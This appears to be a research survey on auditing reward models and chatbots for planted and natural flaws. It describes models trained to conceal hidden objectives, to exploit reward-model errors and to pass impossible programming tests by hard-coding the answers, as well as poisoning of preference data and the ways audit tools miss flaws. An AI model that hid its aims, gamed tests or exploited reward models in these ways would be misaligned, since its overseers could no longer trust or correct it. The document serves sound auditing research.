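All of these trace experiments used text-writing models, not judges. The closest in subject matter is *Diff Mining* (2026), which examines a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, a type of AI judge, and then trained to hide those beliefs. One of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The method compares the next-word predictions of two versions of a model. It identified words related to individual beliefs, along with "AI", which reflects their common theme.

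No comparable experiment on a reward model appears to have been published. Fein and colleagues examined the activations of real reward models, but compared contrasting examples within each model rather than comparing the model with an earlier version. Nadaf describes research on the internal workings of reward models as almost non-existent.

Part of the practical difficulty is that Patchscope and steering both reveal a trace through the words a model produces, and a reward model produces only a score. An auditor could multiply the average activation difference by the weights of the scoring layer, but would get only a single number, a rough estimate of how much the trace raises or lowers the score. The auditor still wouldn't know what the trace is about. Inserting the difference into the language model that the developers built the reward model from might solve this, because the original language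 model can still produce words.

Reward models may also be less likely to form such a trace. A language model that trains only on documents about cakes makes better predictions if it represents cakes all the time. But a reward model's training penalty depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so a trace that adds the same amount to both can't reduce it directly. A constant trace could still reduce the penalty indirectly if it made later layers more sensitive to a planted phrase, so this argument doesn't rule out traces in reward models. The argument also doesn't apply to judges that write out their verdicts, because they usually learn by predicting words, as chatbots do.

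How the experimenter plants the flaw probably matters too. Fine-tuning a finished judge only on answers containing "in plain terms" uses narrow data, as in the cases where traces appeared in language models. In the poisoning attacks described earlier, the attacker tampers with a small part of a large preference dataset, so the planted flaw is mixed with ordinary comparisons from the start. If the overfitting account also holds for judges, poisoning should leave a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning, even when both judges give the phrase the same bonus.

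## The same planted behaviour built by different training methods

Two 2026 studies of chatbots test whether the training method makes the same planted behaviour easier or harder to find, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits in seven ways and compared how well white-box tools detected them. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace asked whether models with planted behaviours remain otherwise normal, and whether this affects an audit.

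### Seven ways to plant a habit

The three habits were giving false advice about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F), favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models from two language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters.

Six of the seven methods are post-hoc, meaning they give a finished chatbot extra training. The extra data can be example conversations that show the habit, documents such as news articles that imply it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows it. The researchers used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

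For the answer pairs they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. If a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, the penalty is

−log σ( β · log(P₂(a) / P₁(a)) − β · log(P₂(b) / P₁(b)) )

where P₁ is the model's probability for an answer before this training, P₂ is its probability now, and β sets the scale. This is the Bradley–Terry penalty for reward models, with a log ratio in place of the score. With β = 1, a model that has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b has the same penalty as a reward model that gives a an 80% chance of winning. DPO uses the same data as reward-model training, in much the same way, so it is the method here that bears most directly on judges.

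The seventh method, integrated training, has no extra stage. OLMo's developers published all of its training data, so the researchers could rerun its original DPO stage with a few changes. For the Italian food habit, an AI model rewrote the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the 378,301 pairs. For the other two habits, the researchers added pairs, and the altered share stayed below 2.5%.

Learning a planted habit alongside everything else, as in the poisoning attacks described earlier, is closer to how a judge acquires a natural flaw from preference data. By contrast, one post-hoc version of the submarine habit needed only 368 training examples, all of them about that habit.

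Integrated training is still artificial. A model probably learns a natural preference for length from a large share of the comparisons, while these habits came from about 2% of them, each on a single topic. Szablewski and colleagues expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results, and behaviours acquired before the preference stage to be even harder to detect.

### Matching the expression rates

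A habit that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often. On 435 test prompts, nearly every version's rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The exceptions were the two OLMo versions that learned the cake habit from documents, which had rates of 23% and 24%, compared with 31% for the integrated version.

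The rates differed much more between habits. The integrated OLMo models gave false cake advice in 31% of answers (against 3% for the unmodified model), favoured Italian food in 12% (against 3%) and mentioned submarines in 81% (against 21%). The Italian food habit was therefore weak, and only comparisons between versions of the same habit are fair.

Models that show the same habit equally often can still differ in when they show it. A model that favours Italian food in 12% of answers might do so occasionally on every question about food, or almost always on questions about dinner parties and never otherwise. The researchers suspect that their training methods produced differences of this kind. They also checked whether an AI investigator could guess the habit from ordinary answers. It seldom could, except that it often guessed the submarine habit in OLMo models that had learned it from documents,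 so the researchers left that method out of the main results for submarines.

### How well the tools detected each version

One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers ran each chatbot and an earlier version of it on 20 prompts unrelated to the habit, and gave the oracle the differences between their activations. An AI investigator that had not been told the habit guessed it from the oracle's descriptions, and another model marked the guess as right or wrong.

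With activation oracles and steering, the integrated version was essentially the hardest or second hardest to read for every habit, in both model families. Results with the logit lens were less consistent, and the integrated version of the Italian food habit was one of the easier ones to read. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods often changed from habit to habit, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma.

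These differences are probably not just noise, because the results hardly changed when the researchers retrained the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders. The content of the data mattered more than its order. The researchers also used the same methods to train more submarine models on pairs written entirely by an AI model. These models were consistently harder to read, although they expressed the planted behaviour at similar rates.

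### Students that learned from other chatbots

The researchers also used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. Each teacher had one of the habits, and its students came from the other model family, because related models can pass on traits through hidden signals in their text. They trained 96 students, matched their expression rates too, and reported results for 87.

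| How the model got its habit | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Imitating any directly trained teacher | 16.3% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained with post-hoc DPO | 6.0% |
| Imitating a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

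Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc training data have an unnatural style, which makes their effect on a model easier to spot. A student model trains only on its teacher's answers, which show the habit in the teacher's usual style.

But distillation does not always hide a habit. Some teachers had no special training and showed the habit only because of written instructions, and their students were among the easier ones to read. That result is hard to interpret because some of those students also showed the habit where they shouldn't.

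Judges can learn in a similar way, since developers sometimes train reward models on another AI model's choices. If the result also holds for judges, a flaw that one judge learns from another could be harder to read from activations than the same flaw planted directly.

### Mixed data and reference models

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on how easy the habit was to read. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, the habit became clearly harder to read in two, became clearly easier in two, and changed little in four. Minder and colleagues had found that much smaller amounts of ordinary text weakened the trace.

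Part of the disagreement may be explained by Szablewski and colleagues sometimes giving the mixed versions more training on the habit to keep expression rates equal. The mixed DPO version of the OLMo cake habit saw about 6,750 examples of it, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed version, and this extra training could have cancelled out the dilution from the unrelated data. Those data were also less varied than intended, because about 36% of the dataset used for most of the mixing was duplicates.

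The best results depended on having a reference model. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last layer of an OLMo model trained on submarine conversations. Words related to the habit received 69% of the probability when the researchers first subtracted the earlier version's activations, and about 0.001% when they didn't. For the integrated version, the figures were 3.4% with the subtraction and 0.0001% without it. Flaws inherited from pretraining leave no clean reference model, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

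### Testing whether the model is still normal

Training can plant a behaviour at the intended rate and still damage the model in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) gives an example from *AuditBench*, whose developers trained some models on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Those models mentioned the system or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, often in reply to unrelated prompts. In the comments, one of the AuditBench developers attributed another reported problem, broken reasoning, to training the models without reasoning. Another commenter thought that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for testing audits but that most of the evidence of general damage was weak.

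Wang, Bau and Wallace propose checking models with planted behaviours for such damage. They measure general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation and, for specialised models, accuracy in the relevant field, then divide each score by the original model's score. They also test whether the model's reasoning and activations still look natural.

To test the reasoning, they show another AI model some solutions to school maths problems by the planted model and the original, and ask it which of the two wrote a new solution. If it is right in a share d of cases, the naturalness score is

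min(2(1 − d), 1)

so guessing at chance (d = 0.5) gives a score of 1, and always being right gives 0. For activations, they use Patchscope to turn the average difference between the two models into words. The score is the share of words that do not relate to the planted behaviour.

They applied these tests to 80 models from Pando, a published collection. Each model had been trained to follow a hidden rule about whether to recommend buying a car. The models had trained on one-word answers, and their reasoning scored 0.47. Retraining them on the same rules with DPO raised the reasoning score to 0.88 and conversation quality from 86% to 94% of the original model's level.

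The tests also covered 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. The models trained on documents about cakes had the clearest traces in their activations, where 23% to 25% of the words related to the habit. Mixing in ordinary text did not help. DPO generally did less damage than the other methods.

### Merging back towards the original

Wang, Bau and Wallace also try to repair the damage by model merging, which averages the weights of the planted model and the original:

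W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

W₀ is a weight in the original model, W₁ is the same weight after planting, and q is between 0 and 1. If planting moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, merging with q = 0.8 sets it to 0.58. Moving the weights slightly back towards their original values is meant to reduce the side effects of planting while keeping the planted behaviour.

Merging worked in a medical chatbot trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, the chatbot gave the biased answer about as often as before merging, roughly three times in four. The bias became too weak for the researchers' purposes only at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's level. On average, though, merging added only 0.003 to 0.012 to the combined score of models trained with DPO, because most of them were already close to the original.

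### Auditing 163 biased medical chatbots

The chatbot with the age bias belongs to a larger set based on Llama-3.1-8B. Other models in the set favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, or low doses for Asian patients. Training covered only the choice of answer, so any written reasoning came from behaviour the model had already learned. Of the many versions trained, 163 passed a threshold for showing their bias often with the trigger and seldom without it. Because they only had to pass a threshold, they were matched less closely than Szablewski and colleagues' models.

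An AI auditor then examined each model. It saw ten of the model's answers, could ask further questions, and received a score from 1 to 5 for its description of the bias. The auditor tended to score higher when the model stated the bias more often in its reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Models with the race bias mentioned race as a reason in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias. The auditor found the race bias easiest to identify, followed by gender and then age.

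That correlation covers all three biases, so the large differences between them may explain much of it. It still makes sense that an auditor who can read "because the patient is Asian" in a model's reasoning doesn't need a white-box tool. A reward model writes no reasoning, so its auditor has no such text to read.

White-box tools helped with the race bias but not reliably with the others. In one case, steering towards honesty made a model with the age bias invent a lithium prescription. The auditor pursued the theory that the model linked bipolar disorder with lithium, and never tested the patient's age. It scored 1.00, compared with 3.11 without steering.

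A model's resemblance to the original was not consistently related to how easy it was to audit. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers, and counted the bias-related words it produced. Among models with the race bias, the more medically accurate ones produced more of these words (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender or age bias, those that were better at conversation produced fewer (−0.40 and −0.49).

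The links to the auditor's actual success were weaker. Wang, Bau and Wallace calculated 60 correlations between their measures and the auditor's scores, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Among models with the gender bias, those that were better at conversation tended to be harder to audit (a correlation of −0.37).

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The 19 OLMo models provide the strongest evidence that models closer to the original are easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace applied the logit lens to them without a reference and found that words related to the habit were more prominent in models with better general knowledge (correlation 0.76), better conversation (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). This seems to contradict Szablewski and colleagues, who found that more realistic training tended to hide the same habits.

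Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of realism. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* distinguishes realistic training, in which the behaviour arises as it might in real development, from realistic behaviour, in which the finished model still acts like one a company might release. Integrated training is meant to make the training realistic, while Wang, Bau and Wallace measure how realistic the behaviour is, and a model can do well on both.

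The positive correlations appeared only with the logit lens without a reference. Neither activation oracles nor the logit lens with a reference showed a significant correlation. The integrated submarine model, for example, was one of the hardest to read with an activation oracle but ranked first of five with the logit lens without a reference.

Even in the model that ranked first, words counted as related to submarines received only 0.087% of the probability, compared with 0.016% in the two models trained on conversations. These words included "ships", "defenders" and "/sub", which might have nothing to do with submarines. In Szablewski and colleagues' own run, readings at the same layer without a reference were no higher than they expected from noise. An auditor who didn't already know about the habit would probably not have noticed it in any of the five models.

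A less damaged model could still be easier to interpret for a good reason, if it uses its existing concepts to produce the planted behaviour. One of the car-buying models usually answered "no" when the brand was BMW. After retraining with DPO, "BMW" rose from an average rank of 23 to 8 in the logit lens results for those cases, and the auditor reconstructed the rule more accurately.

But Wang, Bau and Wallace state that their correlations don't establish causes. Most of the pattern in the 19 OLMo models comes from the difference between DPO and the other methods, so something else about DPO could explain it. They also found a misleading correlation in the original car-buying models, where better general ability went with easier audits. This held even for an auditor that saw only ten questions and answers and never examined the model, so the model's ability couldn't have helped it. The correlation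 probably arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when planted. When the researchers compared each model with a version retrained on the same rule, a robust link remained for only one of nine tools, again the logit lens.

A more direct test would audit the same model before and after merging, using a value of q that leaves its expression rate unchanged. This test would still be imperfect, because merging shrinks every change that training made, including any trace of the planted behaviour.

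Both studies used small models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, none of them judges, and behaviours that the researchers had chosen.

### An equivalent experiment on a reward model

To repeat the comparison on a reward model, researchers would need a public preference dataset and a language model to build on. To plant the earlier bonus for "in plain terms" in the integrated version, they would add the phrase to the preferred answer in about 2% of the comparisons and train the reward model on the whole set. For a post-hoc version, they would first train a clean reward model, then continue training it on comparisons in which the answer with the phrase always wins. They could also train a student from another model family on either reward model's choices between ordinary answers, some of which would need to contain the phrase.

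A reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so the researchers would have to match the size of the bonus relative to the typical gap between two ordinary answers. Suppose the phrase adds 3 points in one judge, where the typical gap is 2 points, and 0.6 points in another, where the gap is 0.4. The bonus is 1.5 times the typical gap in both, so the flaws are equally strong. The researchers would also need to match leakage and accuracy on pairs without the phrase.

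The tests of normality would need changes too. A reward model produces no conversation or reasoning to grade, so the closest substitute is how often it agrees with a clean reward model on ordinary pairs. Merging would have to use that clean reward model, because the original language model has no scoring layer to average with.

Activation oracles might work if the researchers trained one to describe a reward model's activations. The logit lens would need either Nadaf's adaptation or the original language model's output step. The researchers should try every tool with and without the clean reward model as a reference, since having a reference made the largest difference in the chatbots. The same judges would also have natural flaws, such as a preference for longer answers, which the researchers could measure with counterfactual pairs before the audit began.

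## What happened when audits searched for planted and for natural flaws

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy came close to testing one audit on both kinds of flaw. They searched a working reward model for biases nobody had planted, then tested part of the same method on reward bonuses they had added themselves. Most other audits that could be checked against known flaws have examined chatbots, which an auditor can question. Xu and colleagues predicted a judge's errors from its activations, which is a different task because they had chosen the misleading cues in advance.

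### How the search works

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork model in the earlier tables. Because a judge's preferences can change with the subject, Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics separately, from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams. Language models wrote the questions for each topic, and six open chatbots of different sizes answered them. The search then ran as follows:

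1. A language model reads several answers to the same question, with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the scores.
2. Another language model rewrites answers to add each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature, and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better version.
4. The search keeps the candidates that the reward model likes most and the reference judge likes least.
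5. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and the search returns to step 2.

In step 1, the researchers reversed the scores to direct the language model's attention to undesirable features. The model looked for features of the answers that appeared to score worst, which were the answers the reward model had scored highest. The researchers also didn't tell the language model that they were looking for reward-model biases, in case it just listed biases described in its training data.

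The search started with 64 candidates for each topic. After each round it kept 16 and generated four variations of each, so it tested 320 candidates over five rounds. It then passed the best 10 on for further checks.

As a formula, the bias strength introduced earlier is

B = average of [ s(x, y₊) − s(x, y₋) ]

where s is the reward model's score, x is a question, and y₊ and y₋ are versions of an answer with and without the feature. The reference judge gives no scores, so its measure W is the share of pairs in which it picks y₊, with a tie counting as half. A feature is a bias if B is above 0 and W is below 0.5. Suppose a feature changes the score by +2.0, +1.0 and −0.6 in three pairs, and the reference judge picks the version with the feature once. Then B is 0.8 and W is 0.33, so the feature would count as a bias if the pattern held over many more pairs.

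Step 4 balances the two measures by giving priority to candidates for which no other candidate has both a higher B and a lower W. A feature that the reward model favors only slightly can therefore survive if the reference judge strongly disfavors it.

### Natural biases in a working reward model

The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues retested them on new questions with three rewriting models and accepted a result only if it was statistically significant with at least two of the three. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the reference judge. In the table, the first three features passed and the last two failed.

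| Feature added to the answer | Topic | Change in score with each rewriter | Reference judge's choice of it (50% = no preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
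| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

Three of the seven failures, including "Hope this helps!", failed only because the reference judge did not clearly dislike the feature. The reward model's preference for it was confirmed. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.9 gives an answer with the phrase a 71% chance of beating the same answer without it. A closing pleasantry shouldn't affect the grade of a Python answer, so this is misgrading, but the study's definition excludes it because the reference judge was indifferent. This natural flaw closely resembles the planted bonus for "in plain terms", since it depends on an exact phrase that almost never appeared in the sampled answers.

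In the other four failures, the effect depended too much on which rewriter was used. Long bullet points raised the score by 6.37 when one rewriter added them, but by only 0.27 when another did. To save money, the search had used a single rewriter, GPT-5 mini, until the final checks, and GPT-5 mini produced the largest effect in all four cases. Choosing the best of 320 candidates on one rewriter's results will tend to favour features that this rewriter adds in a way the reward model scores highly.

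People can disagree about whether a confirmed bias is a flaw. In one example, a user asked for confirmation that aircraft trails are a cover for population control, and the original answer was "I can't help with that." The rewritten version added a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the subject was causing distress. The reward model preferred the version with the suggestion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually didn't. Wang and colleagues checked by hand that the features were undesirable, but reasonable people could prefer the added suggestion here.

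### Triple spaces and invented details

The search found triple spaces by accident, after one of the sampled answers contained a typing error. Nobody is likely to list triple spaces as a feature to test. The first candidate was "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score (a bias strength of −0.40). A variation, repeated words, lowered it more (−0.76). The next, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. A search that immediately dropped every feature with a negative bias strength would have stopped before reaching triple spaces.

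The researchers tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The average effect was positive in 13 and negative in 7, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, with Python debugging also strongly negative (−2.20). The mean across topics was about +0.07, so an auditor who pooled them would have seen almost no effect. Like a backdoor, the bias depends on a condition, but this one is hard to state. The bias held mostly for conversational questions that call for plain text, with exceptions.

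The finding about invented details began with the unsourced quotations. Users in that topic ask about plausible events that never happened, so a good answer should acknowledge that the events can't be confirmed. One user asked whether a newspaper had corrected an opinion poll. The original answer said it couldn't provide information about specific articles, and the rewritten one added a denial attributed to an invented editor.

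Wang and colleagues suspected a wider problem, so they wrote a broader feature by hand that covered specific false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52, but the reference judge chose the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. The automatic search supplied the lead, but people recognised what it might mean, so counting only what the search found would leave out this larger bias.

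### Bonuses planted outside the reward model

For the planted test, the researchers chose three features that a simple text search can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score whenever the feature was present. They subtracted the same bonus from the scores of a second copy, which served as the reference. They added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that affects a grade.

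They tested only step 1, proposing features. A run succeeded if the proposals included the feature with the bonus. They ran each condition only ten times, so the success rates are very uncertain. Seven successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

How often the feature appeared in the sampled answers made a large difference. Recall, the share of runs that proposed the right feature, was highest when many answers had it and many didn't. A simple calculation shows why. If a share p of answers have a feature and the language model reads k answers, the chance that it sees at least one of each kind is

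1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With eight answers, this chance is 99% for a feature that half of answers have, 34% for one that 95% have, 8% for one that 1% have, and 0.8% for a phrase that appears in one answer in 1,000. Of the planted flaws, step 1 is therefore least able to propose backdoors with rare triggers.

The result for noise is harder to interpret. For the "Sure" opening, the language model still proposed relevant features when the noise was far larger than the bonus, even though the scores then contained little information about the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that the language model doesn't strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones. It may propose an opening just because it is conspicuous. Runs with no bonus would show how often it proposes the relevant features by luck.

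The researchers conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair for features like headings, which a language model would suggest early, but it has much less bearing on triple spaces. Five of the 17 natural candidates, including triple spaces and "Hope this helps!", appeared in essentially none of the sampled answers, so step 1 was unlikely to detect them directly. The search found the triple-space bias through the rounds of variation, which the planted test left out.

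A comparison of search designs also suggests that those rounds matter. Each design tested 320 candidates. Five rounds of variation did best, three came second, and testing everything in one round did worst. The researchers ran each design only once, so the ranking could change.

The results from the two halves of the study therefore can't be combined into one success rate. Recall on natural biases is unknown, and recall on planted ones was measured for only three easy features and one step of the method.

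### An explainer trained on reward-model scores

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, also looked for natural biases by adding and removing features. They trained a small language model to read two answers and describe what made a reward model score one of them higher. To check each description, they added the described feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A description passed if the first change raised the score and the second lowered it, by any amount. They then trained this model to prefer passing descriptions to failing ones.

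After this training, 38% to 48% of descriptions passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without the training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's descriptions passed. If rewrites moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass, so many plausible descriptions are still wrong about what affects the score.

To find biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues started with 50 pairs of answers. They kept only descriptions that passed both checks and came from pairs where the reward model had disagreed with a human preference. Another language model grouped these into six biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, adding loosely related material, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Padding and assertive wording match flaws that other researchers had found in other reward models. The bias involving precise statements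 of uncertainty seems to conflict with the hedging penalty described earlier, though "80–90% confidence" may sound more expert than "I'm not sure".

The study didn't plant a bias or test whether the explainer could recover a known one, so its recall is unknown too. It offers indirect evidence that the biases were real. Further training on answers with these biases raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of exploitable flaws from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain on that test didn't depend on finding the biases.

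### Four teams and a chatbot with a hidden objective

Audits of planted behaviour in chatbots have clearer success rates. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the exercise mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot learned to exploit invented errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The company's researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented 52 of these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The chatbot also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim to please reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it to conceal this aim. The exercise tested whether auditors could explain the behaviour of a chatbot rather than a judge.

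Four teams investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open exploration, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. This fits the idea that the data were crucial, but if the four teams were equally able and exactly one failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

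Each successful team found the small part of the training data that described the 52 errors, and could then read the list or ask the chatbot for it. One researcher on the best team did this in 90 minutes by giving the chatbot the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and using a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active.

An ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well as this method, which at first seemed like a way to extract a secret from the model. The sparse autoencoder did better when starting from a recipe with unexpected chocolate. A text search only found more recipes, while the autoencoder showed active features related to reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off changed whether the chatbot added chocolate.

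Auditors looking for a natural flaw in a judge would rarely find such documents, because a preference like length bias comes from many ordinary comparisons. The teams also got clues by talking to the chatbot, which rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but a reward model can't answer such questions.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and found that some clues from the original chatbot did not reliably reappear. One method of finding clues is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may not have learned to conceal information in that role. Another is to have it complete a description of its own odd behaviour. In the original chatbot, these methods revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.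 In the new one, 100 attempts with each revealed almost nothing after the concealment training.

A sparse autoencoder feature was more promising. It activated when the chatbot exploited different supposed errors, for example by adding film recommendations or needless decimal places, and on the documents describing those errors. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers already knew the answer when they found the connection, and they ran no auditing exercise, so it is unclear whether a blinded team would have noticed it.

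### Fourteen behaviours and a less capable investigator

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The 14 planted behaviours range from constant flattery to a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The model learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents about it, then went through one of two kinds of training to stop it from confessing. The stronger kind explicitly penalised confessions.

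The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 starting texts at once, and the chatbot continued them as raw text outside the chat format. This worked particularly well on chatbots trained on documents, with success rates of 82.6% and 86.6% for the two kinds of concealment training. These chatbots had learned to continue documents about their own behaviour, so the tool was probably drawing out text close to their training data.

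The training method had a large effect on how hard the chatbots were to audit. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on chatbots trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on chatbots trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training. For the second group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on average lowered it on both groups with the stronger concealment training.

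One behaviour resembled a backdoor. The chatbot gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and white-box tools didn't help. But when a tool had the chatbot write users' messages, the chatbot revealed the trigger by inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the chatbot treated people from different companies. With the weaker concealment training, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the chatbot and 14 of 16 on the other.

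### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can reveal good evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. They checked each tool's output separately for evidence of the known behaviour, and some tools that did well on this test were of little use in a full audit.

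The tool let the investigator have the chatbot continue raw text. When the investigator had to write the starting texts itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs.

In other runs, the investigator used the tool but misread the result. One chatbot passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, a relevant clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another chatbot grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the chatbot was sycophantic.

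A tool can also make an audit worse. Steering the chatbots towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead of the real ones. The same kind of steering had misled the auditor of the medical chatbots.

Because of this gap, a low audit score may reflect the flaw, the tool or the investigator, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same output. A search like the one for triple spaces leaves less to interpret, because rewriting answers and scoring them tests each guess directly, but thinking of the right guess is still the difficult part.

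### A flaw that nobody planted

*AuditBench* also contained an unintended flaw. After the first audits, the researchers used a language model to search 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour other than the planted one. The search showed that some chatbots kept writing after their reply had ended and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of transcripts, almost all of them from chatbots with the stronger concealment training.

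The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the chatbot's reply should have been. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the chatbots, the worst one's rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. They then reran all their experiments.

For an audit's purposes, this flaw is natural because nobody intended it and it wasn't on the answer key. It was easy to see because it was frequent and left visible text. The language model flagged other unintended behaviours, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further attempts. They may have been rare accidents, or flaws that appear only under conditions the new attempts didn't meet.

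### The audits compared

| Study | Type of flaw | Auditor's access | Result and measure of success | Answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, main search | Natural biases in a reward model | Answers and scores | 10 of 17 candidates confirmed on new questions | No |
| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, recall test | Bonuses added to a reward model's score | Answers and scores | Whether step 1 proposed the feature; best when it was neither rare nor universal | Yes, three features |
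| He and colleagues | Natural biases in a reward model | Answers, scores and human preferences | Six candidate biases based on descriptions that passed both rewriting checks | No |
| Anthropic | Planted objective in a chatbot | Model and training data for three teams; no training data for the fourth | Three of four teams explained the behaviour | Yes |
| Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues | The same objective in another chatbot | Outputs and activations | Almost no confessions after concealment training; one related internal feature | Yes, but no blind audit |
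| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | 14 planted behaviours in 56 chatbots | Chat, plus one black-box or white-box tool | Correct behaviour among ten guesses: 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Yes |

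## Whether audit success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones

None of these audits measured what share of a judge's natural flaws a method finds, so developers have to infer it from tests with planted flaws. The inference needs four premises:

1. The tool found the planted flaw because of the flaw itself, and not because of a trace left by the planting.
2. Natural flaws have the property that the tool relied on.
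3. The auditor would recognise a natural flaw as a flaw.
4. Tools that do better on planted flaws also do better on natural ones.

The premise that audit tools rank in the same order on planted and natural flaws is useful mainly for choosing between tools. It could be true even if every tool did much worse on natural flaws, so a judge that passed an audit might still be flawed.

### What a clean audit is worth

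Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a judge has a serious natural flaw. (Almost every judge has small ones.) The audit raises a false alarm for 10% of judges without a serious flaw. Let p be the chance of a flaw before the audit, d the share of flawed judges that the audit detects, and f the false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the judge is flawed is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

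In this example, half of the judges are flawed and the audit wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If the audit detects 90% of flaws, the chance that a passing judge is flawed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. But if the 90% was measured on planted flaws and the audit detects only 40% of natural ones, the chance is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. Out of 100 judges, 75 would then pass and 30 of those would be flawed, but the developer couldn't tell from a clean report which detection rate applied.

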